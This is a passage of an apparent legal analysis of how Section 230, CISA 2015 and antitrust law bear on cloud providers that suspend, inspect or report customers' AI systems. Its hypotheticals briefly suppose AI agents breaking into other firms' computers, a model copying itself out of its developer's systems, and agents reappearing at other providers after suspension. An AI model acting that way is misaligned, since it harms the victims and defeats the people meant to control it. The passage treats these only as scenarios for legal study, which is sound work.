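These cases seem to differ mainly in what the plaintiffs could allege. Vimeo had published specific rules, identified the videos that broke them and, in *Domen*, warned the customer first. Neither plaintiff gave the court a convincing reason to think Vimeo had acted for another purpose, whereas Thompson and e-ventures each alleged a financial motive. A provider would therefore probably have a better chance of early dismissal if it had a published rule covering the AI system's behavior and told the customer which rule the system broke. Many providers have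 rules against hacking, which would cover Case A, but fewer are likely to have a clear rule about a model that *could* do something dangerous.

### Competitors, pretexts and uneven enforcement

A competitive motive is the most dangerous allegation for a large cloud company that sells its own AI models. *Enigma* excludes objections based on competition from the meaning of "objectionable", and e-ventures used similar evidence to attack good faith, so a customer can use the same facts for both arguments. Even the lenient first opinion in *Domen* distinguished Vimeo's conduct from "anti-competitive conduct or self-serving behavior in the name of content regulation."

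The judges in Daystar noted that the network had not alleged that Vimeo's stated reason was a pretext for its real one, or that Vimeo had called the vaccine videos a good fit for its service. A cloud provider could have trouble on the second point if its sales staff welcomed a biology company's model and its security staff suspended the same model a month later. The two decisions can be consistent if the provider learned something in between, but it may have to produce evidence of what it learned.

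Uneven enforcement is weaker evidence by itself, since no provider catches everything, but it becomes stronger when the exceptions benefit the provider. Suppose a cloud provider suspends a customer's model in Case C because it gives detailed answers about pathogens, while the provider's own model gives similar answers and stays on sale. The customer could plausibly allege that safety was an excuse. The provider might respond that its own model has filters and the customer's does not. That could well be a good response, but a judge usually cannot accept it on a motion to dismiss, because it depends on evidence about both models.

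In Case A, a provider that competes with the customer could more easily establish good faith, because complaints from the victims and logs of the attack traffic would show that it had an urgent reason to act. In Case B, the rivalry matters less because the account holder's claim is weak anyway.

### Suspensions that a government asked for

None of the decisions discussed here settles whether a provider acts "voluntarily" under Section 230 when it suspends an AI system at a government's request. A security agency may make such a request if it is the first to notice that the system is attacking other computers.

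The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a related question in *State v. Sharak* (2026). Google had scanned a man's photo uploads, found what it thought was child sexual abuse material and reported him. He argued that Google had searched his files on the state's behalf, partly because Section 230(c)(2) encourages companies to scan. As Goldman reports, the court answered that the statute does not "require, reward, or incentivize" scanning, and that encouragement alone would not have made Google a government agent. The case concerned police searches, not the word "voluntarily", but it suggests that a company can share a government's aims and still make its own decision.

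An ordinary reading would then distinguish between a request and an order. If an agency sends the provider a suspicious address, and the provider checks its own logs, agrees and suspends the account, the provider has acted voluntarily. If a court orders the suspension, the provider has not acted voluntarily and would need one of the protections that other statutes offer for obeying orders. Threats are harder to classify, because a customer could argue that a provider acted under compulsion if an official had threatened its government contracts. The provider's best reply would be that it had enough evidence to suspend the system without the threat, which is another reason to keep a record of its own investigation.

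At least some lawmakers seem to think Section 230 can protect services that act on a government's request. *Section 230 Legislation Tracker*, by Vinals Musquera, Hickey and colleagues, describes a bill before the Senate, the COLLUDE Act, that would remove the protection from services that restrict political speech because a government asked them to, except where the request has a legitimate law enforcement or national security purpose. The bill would be unnecessary if Section 230 did not already protect these services. However, the views of a bill's sponsors are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1996.

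### The publisher route

Section 230(c)(1) bars treating an interactive computer service "as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It is most familiar from libel cases, where it protects a website that leaves up a user's false statement. Many courts also apply it when a service takes material down, reasoning that publishers decide what to leave out as well as what to print.

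*Haywood v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, is a typical example. Amazon had removed all of Charles Haywood's book reviews and banned him from posting more, citing two reviews that broke its rules. Haywood argued that only Section 230(c)(2), with its good faith test, covers removals. He relied on an opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas, who had questioned the broad reading of Section 230(c)(1) when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Enigma*. The judge replied that the opinion was not binding and that Ninth Circuit precedent protects decisions to remove material as well as to publish it.

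The two paragraphs ask a provider to prove quite different things:

| Question | Section 230(c)(2)(A) | Section 230(c)(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Must the provider have acted voluntarily and in good faith? | Yes | No |
| Must it have considered the material objectionable? | Yes | No |
| Must the claim treat it as a publisher? | No | Yes |
| Must the information come from someone else? | No | Yes |

Two California cases show that motive matters little under Section 230(c)(1). In *Weiss v. Google* (March 2026), Google had suspended a financial services business's advertisements several times, then permanently. Goldman reports that the state appeals court held the suspension protected "regardless of the reason". In *Tate v. Meta* (April 2026), the influencers Andrew and Tristan Tate said Instagram had closed six of their accounts because of government and corporate pressure. Goldman reports in *Meta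 Defeats Two More Account Termination/Content Removal Lawsuits* that a federal judge dismissed the suit under Section 230(c)(1) and found that they had no factual basis for alleging government involvement. Dozens of similar suits had failed before the Tates' suit.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a federal court in Northern California applied Section 230 in *Ryan v. X Corp.* even though X had allegedly used an AI system to choose which account to suspend. The ruling would help a cloud provider, because automated tools are often the first to flag a customer's system and sometimes suspend the account before any employee reviews it.

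The main objection to this route is that it makes Section 230(c)(2)(A) almost pointless. If Section 230(c)(1) protects every removal whatever the motive, Congress had little reason to require good faith in the next paragraph. The judge in *e-ventures* refused to apply Section 230(c)(1) for this reason. The objection is strong as a matter of statutory interpretation, but courts in the Ninth Circuit have consistently rejected it. The first *Domen* opinion left the question open.

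The Ninth Circuit may narrow Section 230(c)(1). In *Doe v. Meta* (2026), all three judges on a panel urged the court to reconsider its precedents before a larger group of judges, according to Part of the Appeal's *What's the future of the Communications Decency Act in the 9th Circuit?*. One of them, Judge Marsha Berzon, would limit publishing to traditional activities and exclude recommending content or connecting users. Those traditional activities still include deciding whether to "publish, withdraw, or alter content", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*. Her approach would leave websites free to remove posts, but it would not help a provider that needs a court to extend publishing to cover rented servers.

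### Whether renting computers is publishing

The cases above involved reviews, advertisements and social media accounts, all of which the services displayed to the public. A cloud company often does not know what its customers store, and much of that material is never shown to the public.

A cloud customer could use a 2025 ruling about casino apps to argue that enforcing a provider's promise to keep machines running does not treat the provider as a publisher. Players sued Apple and other app-store operators for processing payments in apps that allegedly broke gambling laws. The judge held that processing payments is not publishing. The laws in question applied equally to payment companies such as PayPal, which publish nothing, so enforcing them did not treat the defendants as publishers. Similarly, a promise to keep machines running is the same whether they hold a newspaper's website or a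 company's payroll. Goldman notes in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that the judge invited an immediate appeal.

Courts also disagree about whether Section 230 protects passive hosts. In *Doe v. City of Warwick* (2025), a man sued the operator of an anonymous police tip line after someone used it to send false tips about him. A federal judge in Rhode Island held that the operator was not a publisher, because it described itself as a passive message board or server host and did not review or edit the tips. Goldman calls the ruling clearly wrong, because Section 230 protects a decision to leave material alone as much as a decision to remove it. Two months later, an Arizona court held that Section 230 barred most claims against GoDaddy, which registers domain names and hosts websites, over harmful statements on a site.

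The Rhode Island ruling may be less damaging to a provider that suspends a customer than it first appears, because the judge denied protection to a firm that made no choices about the material it carried. A provider that suspends an AI system does make a choice, and if the system was a public website or chatbot, that choice resembles a publisher's decision to withdraw material.

The result probably depends on what the suspended machines were doing. Section 230(c)(1) fits well if they served a website or a chatbot to the public. It fits less well in Case A, where the agent sends commands to other firms' computers. Those commands are information in a broad sense, but the provider is stopping an intrusion, which nobody would normally call a publication. A model sitting unused on a server in Case B has no audience, and neither does a training run.

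In Case C, if the customer offers its model to the public, the provider can argue that the model's answers are published information and that the suspension withdrew them. Under Section 230(c)(1), it would not have to show that the answers were objectionable or that it acted in good faith. That provision may therefore be the provider's best defense in Case C, where Section 230(c)(2)(A) is weakest, including against an allegation that the provider wanted to hurt a competitor. If the customer uses the model only inside its own laboratory, this advantage largely disappears.

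The information must also come from someone other than the provider. A company that only rents out machines did not create the answers its customer's model gives. This is less clear if the customer's agent runs on a model the cloud company built, because Section 230 treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its source. In June 2026, *CA AR117*, a resolution introduced in the California State Assembly, objected that large technology companies had begun claiming Section 230 protection for their own chatbots' output. A cloud company that relied on Section 230(c)(1) after suspending an agent built on its own model could face the same objection.

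### Promises in the contract

A customer can try to avoid Section 230(c)(1) by suing over a broken promise. The Ninth Circuit accepted this approach in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). A woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee allegedly promised to have them removed. The court held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim but not her claim based on the promise, because Yahoo's duty under the second claim came from the promise, not from its role as a publisher. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the court used similar reasoning to let Facebook users sue for breach of contract over scam advertisements.

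Trial courts have struggled to apply this distinction when a service closes an account. *Tate* and a second case against Meta, *Ligon v. Meta*, were decided in the same federal district on the same day but had different outcomes. Both sets of plaintiffs said Meta had promised notice and a chance to appeal. The judge in *Tate* treated the complaint as an attack on the decision to remove the accounts, which Section 230(c)(1) protects. The judge in *Ligon* held that giving notice and hearing appeals are not publishing, so Section 230 did not bar those parts of the claim. Goldman prefers the *Tate* approach because a duty to give notice or hear an appeal arises only if the service decides to remove something.

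In a footnote, the *Ligon* judge described a wider split over contract claims. Some courts hold that Section 230(c)(1) bars any contract claim over removed content, while others hold that it never bars a claim based on an alleged contractual duty. The judge took a middle position and asked whether the service had made a specific promise meant to override its freedom to remove material. General statements about good faith or content rules were not enough, nor was Ligon's payment for his advertisements. The California court in *Weiss* also distinguished enforcing general policies from breaking a specific promise.

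Cloud customers are likely to do better than social media users under this middle position, because their contracts contain more specific promises. A contract may guarantee that servers will be available for a certain share of each month, or that the provider will keep stored data for a set period after an account closes. Parler claimed a contractual right to 30 days to fix a breach. A court can enforce such promises about the service without judging what the provider should publish.

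Amazon's own litigation is a reason for caution about using Section 230 against these claims. AWS had not raised Section 230(c)(2) against Parler's contract claim, and in *Haywood* Amazon used Section 230(c)(1) against the other claims but not the contract claim. Haywood's contract claim failed because Amazon's conditions let it remove reviews in its "sole discretion". The AWS customer agreement gives Amazon less discretion, since it allows suspension for a security risk only if AWS "reasonably" determines that one exists.

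A provider facing a contract claim may therefore do better under Section 230(c)(2)(A), if it can show good faith. In the Daystar case, the court applied that paragraph to a breach of contract claim and found no precedent excluding such claims from its protection. The court added that the claim would have failed anyway under Vimeo's rules.

### No automatic early appeal

An immunity is less useful if a provider cannot quickly appeal when a judge wrongly refuses it. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit made quick appeals harder for providers in the states where the largest cloud companies are based. The case, *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, arose from thousands of lawsuits claiming that social media platforms addict children. The trial judge had dismissed parts of the claims under Section 230 and let others continue. Meta and TikTok appealed without waiting for the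 case to end.

American federal courts normally allow an appeal only after the final judgment. A narrow exception covers rulings that a later appeal could not correct, such as a ruling that denies a defendant immunity from suit, the right not to go through a trial at all. For example, a government official can often appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit over official acts. A defendant who has only a defense to liability must wait, because a later appeal can still reverse the judgment.

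The judges held that Section 230 gives a defense to liability, not immunity from suit. They admitted that their own court had sometimes called it immunity from suit, including in *Zango*, but no earlier case had decided the point. They agreed with the Tenth Circuit, which they said was the only other appeals court to have directly addressed the question. They also compared Section 230 with laws that explicitly grant immunity from suit, such as a statute that makes certain participants in public health emergencies "immune from suit and liability". Section 230 is still an immunity as this report uses the term, but it does not guarantee that the defendant avoids a trial.

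The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized the decision. Its *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) argues that smaller services will have to pay to fight lawsuits that Section 230 ultimately bars, and may remove more speech to avoid them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had supported the plaintiffs' side, stresses the opposite danger, that defendants who could appeal every ruling separately could make a case last indefinitely.

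This has a limited effect on a provider that suspends AI systems, because a trial judge can still dismiss the customer's suit at the start, as the judges did in *Tate* and *Haywood*. If the judge refuses, the provider can ask for permission to appeal early, but Meta asked for this over an earlier ruling in the same litigation and was refused. Without permission, the provider would have to go through discovery, which could reveal its detection methods, and perhaps a trial. This risk is greatest under Section 230(c)(2)(A), because disputes about good faith depend on evidence.

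The ruling matters less for the remedy that would worry a provider most, a preliminary injunction ordering it to switch the suspended system back on. Federal law separately allows the provider to appeal that order immediately. The provider would also have to ask for the order to be paused during the appeal, or the system could be running again before the appeals court decides.

One remark in the opinion could help customers, however. Section 230(e)(3) bars both bringing a "cause of action" and imposing "liability" under inconsistent state or local law. Meta argued that the first phrase must mean immunity from suit, or it would add nothing. The Ninth Circuit suggested that Congress may have wanted it to cover injunctions, since "liability" could mean only damages. Because this subsection covers only state and local law, a customer with a federal antitrust claim could argue that Section 230(c)(2),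 which refers only to being "held liable", protects the provider from damages but not from an order to restore service. The court did not decide this, and its remark was only one possible explanation of the wording.

### Exclusions and pending bills

Under Section 230(e), the statute does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law, or certain sex trafficking claims. The exclusion for criminal law matters if a provider does more than suspend its own customer, for example by breaking into a machine elsewhere to stop an agent that has already moved there.

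The Ninth Circuit reads Section 230's intellectual property exclusion as covering only federal rights, but Goldman notes that courts elsewhere have not widely accepted this view. An AI developer that protects its model's weights under state trade secret law may therefore have a better chance of avoiding Section 230 if it sues outside the Ninth Circuit.

The current Congress had not repealed or amended Section 230 by early December 2026, but several pending bills would do so. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), from Lindsey Graham, Dick Durbin and eight other senators, would repeal the whole section two years after becoming law, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025). A House bill would end the section after December 31, 2026, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 6746*. Full repeal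 looked unlikely this year. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on the law in March 2026, and Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* reported little support for full repeal.

Narrower bills could matter just as much to a cloud provider. According to Vinals Musquera and colleagues, the Stop the Censorship Act would protect only the removal of unlawful material. A provider could still argue that an agent breaking into computers is unlawful, but it would lose the defense in Case C if the model were legal to own and run. The COLLUDE Act would make early dismissal harder by requiring providers to prove first that the protection applies.

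The Deepfake Liability Act would exclude AI-generated content from Section 230's protection, according to Free Speech Coalition's *Deepfake Liability Act*. The bill targets harmful content that platforms leave online. But if the exclusion also applied to removals, a provider that suspended a chatbot could lose its protection because an AI system had written the material. That would discourage interventions that the bill's supporters presumably want.

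All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress.

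## What the US cybersecurity law of 2015 permits and what it protects

Section 230 offers the weakest protection for the parts of a suspension that don't block anything, such as capturing a customer's traffic, keeping a copy of its machines or warning other firms. CISA 2015 addresses those acts directly. It also authorizes companies to defend their computers against attack, but they can still be sued for doing so, contrary to some summaries of the law. A provider that relies on those summaries when it freezes an AI system could face an expensive lawsuit.

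### The immunity does not cover shutting a system down

In the U.S. Code, Section 1503 (*Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*) allows a private company, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", to monitor information systems, operate defensive measures, and share or receive threat information. Section 1505 (*Protection from liability*, 2024) bars lawsuits over monitoring and over the "sharing or receipt of a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure", but it does not mention operating a defensive measure.

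The confusion probably comes from the words "defensive measure" in that second clause. There they refer to something one company sends to another, such as a firewall rule that blocks a known kind of malicious traffic. The companies have immunity for sending and receiving the rule, but not for what happens when it cuts off a customer.

Even careful readers confuse what the act permits with what it protects from liability. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, includes "implementing protective actions" among the activities the act protects from liability. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* likewise groups defensive measures with monitoring and sharing, and describes companies as "enjoying statutory safe harbor from civil liability" for all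 three.

The legislative history, however, suggests that the immunity does not cover defensive measures. In *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), its report on an earlier version of the bill, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that the liability protection "does not extend to defensive measures". The committee wanted to keep the existing law on such measures because they can have significant effects on networks or in the physical world, but it took no view on whether companies should use them. Congress changed other parts of the bill before passing it, including removing an exception that preserved lawsuits over gross negligence and willful misconduct. But the final immunity still leaves out defensive measures, as the committee described.

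The two cybersecurity bills that the House passed in April 2015 offered no broader immunity. The Protecting Cyber Networks Act and the National Cybersecurity Protection Advancement Act both authorized defensive measures, but they limited immunity to monitoring, sharing and a good-faith failure to act on shared information. An earlier bill, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, which the House passed in 2013 and the Senate never took up, was broader. It would have protected "decisions" that a company made in good faith, for cybersecurity purposes, based on threat information. That wording would easily cover a decision to suspend a customer.

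CISA 2015 at most authorizes the suspension itself, and whether it does depends on the threat, the system and the kind of measure.

### Whether there is a cybersecurity threat

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describe a cybersecurity threat as an action, not protected by the First Amendment, on or through a computer system that could lead to an unauthorized attempt to harm a system or its data. Harm includes loss of confidentiality as well as damage or disruption. A defensive measure is any step, applied to a system or its data, that detects, prevents or mitigates a "known or suspected" threat.

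Because the definition includes the word "suspected", a suspension can qualify even if the provider's suspicion proves wrong. The definition also doesn't require the suspicion to be reasonable. A provider with no evidence would still struggle to qualify, because it must act for a "cybersecurity purpose", meaning to protect a system or data from a threat or vulnerability.

Case A, in which an agent is breaking into other firms' computers, easily meets this test. On the facts of the Modal incident, the provider has a second argument, because a defensive measure can also address a "security vulnerability", which is any feature of software or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. An application that runs any visitor's code without a login may well qualify. If it does, the provider could justify acting against the application without proving anything about the agent using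 it.

In Case B, the account holder gave false details. The definition of a threat excludes an action that "solely" violates a consumer's terms of service. This exclusion is narrow, because many cloud customers are businesses and because a violation that also endangers a system remains a threat. But a false name does not endanger a system by itself. The provider has a better argument if somebody stole the model's weights. The theft was an attack on the confidentiality of the developer's data, and stopping the copy from running or spreading arguably mitigates that attack. The same argument works if the model copied itself out of the developer's systems. Without evidence of either, the provider can show only that the customer lied and that the account contains an unexplained file.

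Case C probably fails here because the definition covers harm to computers and data, while a pathogen harms people. A model's ability to do something is also not an "action", and some of its answers may be speech that the First Amendment protects. A model suspected of being good at hacking would come closer to meeting the definition, but the provider would still need to identify something happening on or through a system that might lead to an attack. A large computing load would not be enough, because the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence meant to exclude authorized activity, such as heavy use of bandwidth, that causes trouble only incidentally.

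### Whose system, and whose property

The act authorizes a company to operate a defensive measure on its own system "in order to protect the rights or property" of that company. It may also operate one on another company's system, with that company's written consent, to protect that company's rights or property. (A parallel rule covers federal agencies.)

Case A doesn't fit either rule neatly, because the provider is acting on its own system to protect somebody else. A written request from the victims doesn't solve the problem, because their consent would cover only measures on their own computers, and the agent is running on the provider's.

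The provider can reasonably answer that an outgoing attack harms it too. The attack uses the provider's bandwidth, may get its internet addresses blacklisted and may expose it to claims from the victims. The provider's "rights" plausibly include the contractual right to enforce its acceptable-use rules. The law does not require self-protection to be the only motive, so it should not matter that strangers also benefit. The argument is harder to make in a case like Modal's, where the agent did not reach other customers. A provider that wants to use this authorization should record, at the time, the danger to its own network as well as to the victims.

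CISA 2015 also refers to an information system "of" a private entity, with no rule for one that two firms share, such as a rented virtual machine. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer, and one physical server can run many of them for different customers. The provider owns the server, the network and the program that divides the server, while the customer chooses the operating system, installs the software and owns the data.

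The Senate committee wrote of companies monitoring their own networks, "or those of their customers upon authorization and written consent". This suggests that it regarded a customer's system as belonging to the customer rather than the provider, though it may have been thinking of security contractors who work on a client's premises. A provider can largely avoid the question of whose system it is by acting on equipment that is plainly its own, such as by blocking the virtual machine's traffic at its own network switch without touching the machine's contents. Pausing the machine from outside, through the software that runs it, is less certain but still defensible. Logging in to the customer's operating system and shutting down the agent is the riskiest option.

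If a court decided that the virtual machine belonged to the customer, the provider would need the customer's written consent. The suspension clause in the provider's terms might count as consent, but the measure would also have to protect the *customer's* rights or property. Cutting off a customer that is attacking others does not do that. If the customer were itself a victim, as in the Modal incident, a freeze would meet this requirement by protecting the customer's application from an intruder.

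### Freezing, deleting and the word "unusable"

A measure does not count as defensive if it "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system or data that the company does not own. It can still count if someone with authority to consent has agreed to it.

The words "not owned by" are ambiguous when applied to cloud computing. They could describe only the system, which would leave a customer's data on the provider's servers unprotected, or they could describe the data, which would protect the customer's files even there. The Senate committee's paraphrase, "data on an information system not belonging to the private entity", slightly supports the first reading, which favors the provider.

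The federal government's reading slightly favors the customer. According to a footnote in the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), Congress excluded measures that cause substantial harm to "another entity's information systems or data". That wording covers a customer's data wherever it is stored. The guidance does not have the force of law, but a cautious provider should assume that its reading is correct.

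On that assumption, the authorization does not cover deleting a customer's only copy of its model, since that destroys data the provider does not own. A reversible freeze is harder to classify but probably qualifies. It does make a machine "unusable" in the literal sense, but the word appears between "destroys" and "substantially harms", which suggests lasting damage. Isolating an infected computer is also one of the most common responses to an attack, and it would be strange if a law written to encourage cyber defense excluded it.

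This argument weakens the longer the freeze lasts. A customer that loses access for an afternoon has not lost the use of its system in any lasting sense, but three months without access may put it out of business. A sudden pause might also ruin a training run that had taken weeks, which looks like substantial harm. Cutting the network connection is safer than a long freeze or a sudden pause because the machine keeps working.

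The provider can deal with part of this problem in advance by including in its terms the customer's written consent to measures that make a machine unusable. The exclusion should then no longer apply to that customer's property. In Case B, the account holder's consent would not work because the account holder has no authority over stolen weights. Written consent from the model's rightful owner, who has that authority, could bring even deletion back within the definition.

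### What the authorization is worth in court

Even if the provider meets all of these conditions, the act preserves the customer's most likely claim, breach of contract, despite the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law." Under section 1507(g), in the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, nothing in the act may "amend, repeal, or supersede any current or future contractual agreement" or terms of service. A provider that promised 30 days' notice is still bound by that promise, and the customer could win damages for a breach even if the freeze was a lawful defensive measure.

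The authorization is more useful as a defense against claims under statutes that would otherwise forbid the freeze. California's computer crime law, for example, lets the owner or renter of a computer sue someone who knowingly disrupts computer services without permission. A customer might try to sue under that law over a freeze, and the provider could answer that federal law allowed the freeze despite the state law.

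Section 1507(k) supports this answer. It overrides any state "statute or other provision of law" that "restricts or otherwise expressly regulates" an activity the act authorizes. Its effect on claims for conversion, interference and negligence is much less certain. The law behind these claims comes mostly from court decisions, applies to everyone and is not specific to cybersecurity, while the words "otherwise expressly" suggest that Congress had more specific laws in mind.

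The Supreme Court has reached different results on comparable wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a federal statute overriding any state "law or regulation" on boat safety did not prevent a lawsuit over a death caused by a propeller. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a statute overriding state "requirements" for medical devices did prevent injury suits. The wording of CISA 2015 looks closer to the boat statute, which is bad for providers. Congress's separate immunity for monitoring and sharing also counts against them, because it would have added very little if the authorization already defeated every claim.

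Even without overriding these claims, the authorization can help a provider answer them. An interference claim requires showing something improper, which is difficult when a federal statute permits the act. If a clinic whose booking system went down sued a provider for negligence, the provider could cite the authorization as evidence that it acted as a careful company would. But these are arguments on the merits, and a judge may want to hear evidence before accepting them.

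On information sharing, the 2024 guidance from the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice states that the authorization "applies even in contexts where liability protection does not". A company that sends threat information to the FBI outside the official channel, for example, generally loses the immunity but keeps the authorization. The same logic should apply to a suspension, since the act authorizes defensive measures in the same words. But this is an inference, and the guidance does not discuss lawsuits over defensive measures.

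The law firm Wiley argues in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) that the law's "notwithstanding" and preemption language has been critical in letting companies share information without fear of ruinous litigation. This argument is more convincing for sharing information, which the law also gives immunity, than for shutting down a customer.

CISA 2015 gives a provider little reason to suspend a suspected dangerous system. Under section 1505(c), the act creates no duty to warn others or to act on a warning. A provider that receives a credible report about a customer's agent therefore does not violate the act by leaving the agent running. If it freezes the agent, it has to defend that decision with an authorization of uncertain strength. Other law, such as negligence, might still make a provider liable for harm caused by an agent it left running.

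### Inspecting a suspicious workload

The immunity is much more useful before the suspension, when the provider is investigating what the customer's system is doing. Section 1505(a) bars lawsuits over monitoring, which the act defines as acquiring, identifying, scanning or possessing information on a system or passing through it. A provider that captures a suspected agent's traffic could therefore defeat a claim for unlawful interception, which Section 230 does not bar. Federal wiretap law has its own exceptions for service providers, but this immunity does not depend on them.

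The conditions for monitoring are also easier to meet than those for a defensive measure. The provider must have a cybersecurity purpose, but it does not have to be protecting its own rights or property. Under the statute's wording, it can monitor its own network to protect an outside company that the agent is attacking. The Senate committee described the purpose more narrowly, as protecting a company's own networks and those of consenting customers, so this reading is open to dispute.

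The provider may monitor only its own systems, or another company's with that company's "authorization and written consent". Traffic that crosses the provider's network clearly counts as part of its own systems, but the memory of a customer's virtual machine might not, for the reasons given above. A clause in the customer agreement permitting security inspections would remove most of the doubt.

Because monitoring includes possessing information, the immunity also plausibly covers keeping a copy of the frozen machine as evidence. This fills another gap in Section 230. But Section 1507(g) also preserves trade secret and intellectual property rights. A developer could therefore object if the provider kept the model's weights longer than the investigation required or studied them to improve its own product, since neither would serve a cybersecurity purpose.

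In Case C, the immunity does not cover a search for evidence that a model can help make a pathogen. If a provider finds such evidence while looking for intruders, the original search would still have immunity, but the act does not authorize the provider to use the results for another purpose. The provider would need that right under its contract or other law.

Where the immunity applies, a claim may not "lie or be maintained in any court", and the court must dismiss it "promptly". The Ninth Circuit treats Section 230 as only a defense to liability, but a provider could argue that the 2015 law's instruction to dismiss promptly shows that Congress wanted to spare companies the lawsuit itself. The words "in any court" might not cover arbitration, which most of AWS's US customers must use to resolve disputes. The provider would answer that a claim with no legal basis in court has none in arbitration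 either, which seems the more sensible reading.

### Warning other firms

A provider that finds an attacking agent will often want to tell the victims and other cloud companies the agent might move to. Section 1505(b) gives the provider immunity for sharing a "cyber threat indicator", which means information necessary to describe or identify things such as a method of breaking in, a vulnerability, or the channel through which an attacker controls a machine.

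The departments' guidance says, for example, that a newspaper under attack could share the internet addresses sending the malicious traffic, and that a manufacturer could share malware it found on its network before anyone had run it. By analogy, a provider could share the internet addresses an AI agent uses, the weaknesses it exploits and the code that runs it.

Sharing a copy of the whole virtual machine would probably go beyond what the act permits. According to the guidance, the full contents of a compromised computer's hard drive are unlikely to consist only of threat indicators, so sharing them all may fall outside the act. The provider should extract the relevant parts. It must also remove personal information about specific individuals if it knows the information is not directly related to the threat. A model's complete weights are a harder case because they might be necessary to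 recognize a self-copying model, but a digital fingerprint of the file would usually be enough and would reveal nothing else.

The law only partly covers warnings that turn out to be wrong. Some items in the definition allow for error, such as traffic patterns that "appear" to be an attacker gathering technical information. Others, such as a method of defeating a security control, have no such qualifier. A provider is therefore safer describing what it observed than announcing that a customer is malicious. The Ninth Circuit's 2023 ruling for Enigma on words such as "malicious" is another reason to be careful.

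The immunity also covers a provider's warning to the government if the provider uses the Department of Homeland Security's official channel, which includes a web form and an email address, or writes to its own federal regulator about the threat. It can then discuss the same indicator with the FBI and keep the immunity. If it goes to the FBI first, it generally loses this protection, although, according to the guidance, reporting a crime rarely creates liability anyway.

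The customer's contract is also a problem here, because an agent's code is probably customer content, which AWS promises not to disclose voluntarily. Section 1505 bars any "cause of action" over the sharing, which would normally include a claim for breach of contract. But section 1507(g), which preserves contracts, applies to the whole act, including the immunity. The provider's reading, that the immunity covers contract claims, seems slightly better, because the immunity would be worth little if customers could avoid it by pleading a privacy complaint as a breach of contract. Still, neither reading is certain enough to justify sharing the code if a warning based on addresses and attack methods would be enough.

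Experts disagree about how well the definitions fit AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat information, told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that they could cover much of what AI requires. He still wants Congress to add terms for newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on November 20, 2026 that experts see uncertainty over liability as a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. The report suggested long-term liability protection for sharing.

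The table below applies the act to Case A, which clearly involves a cybersecurity threat. Case C would get a "no" in nearly every row.

| Act | Does CISA 2015 authorize it? | Does its immunity cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing traffic on the provider's network | Yes | Yes |
| Looking inside the customer's virtual machine | Yes with written consent; uncertain without it | Same as the authorization |
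| Keeping a copy as evidence | Probably | Probably, but the owner's intellectual property rights survive |
| Throttling or cutting network access | Probably, if it protects the provider too | No |
| Freezing the machine | Arguably, if the freeze is reversible | No |
| Deleting the customer's data | Probably not without the owner's consent | No |
| Sending other firms technical details of the attack | Yes | Yes |
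| Sending other firms a full copy of the machine | Probably not | Probably not |

### When several clouds suspend one customer

An agent that loses its account with one provider may reappear at another, so providers have good reason to act together. But competitors that coordinate their treatment of a customer risk an antitrust claim. CISA 2015 exempts some of this coordination. Under section 1503(e), private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures, or give each other "assistance relating to the prevention, investigation, or mitigation" of a cybersecurity threat.

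Under this exemption, Amazon could tell Microsoft and Google which addresses an agent is using, send them a rule that detects it, and help them trace it through their networks. In 2014, before the exemption existed, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

The exemption does not clearly cover an agreement to cut the customer off. Under section 1507(e), nothing in the act permits price-fixing, dividing up markets, "boycotting" or similar conduct. In antitrust law, a boycott is roughly an agreement among firms not to deal with someone. If three large cloud firms agree to suspend the same AI developer, the developer will call it a boycott and may have nowhere else to buy enough computing power.

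The providers could respond that they were jointly mitigating a threat, which is the kind of "assistance" the exemption protects. They could add that Congress was worried about anticompetitive boycotts, not emergency responses to an intrusion. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence did say it did not want companies to behave anticompetitively "under the guise of cybersecurity", which implies that genuine cybersecurity is different. But the statute's text has no exception for boycotts with good motives, and the largest providers sell AI models that compete with those of many customers. A judge reading such a complaint might well want evidence of why they acted.

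Providers that lose the exemption could still win an antitrust case. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a joint refusal to deal is not always automatically illegal, and that courts should often examine its effect on competition. Several providers that blocked an AI agent for two days while it was breaking into hospitals would have a strong defense under that approach, but they would still have to go through litigation that the exemption could have prevented.

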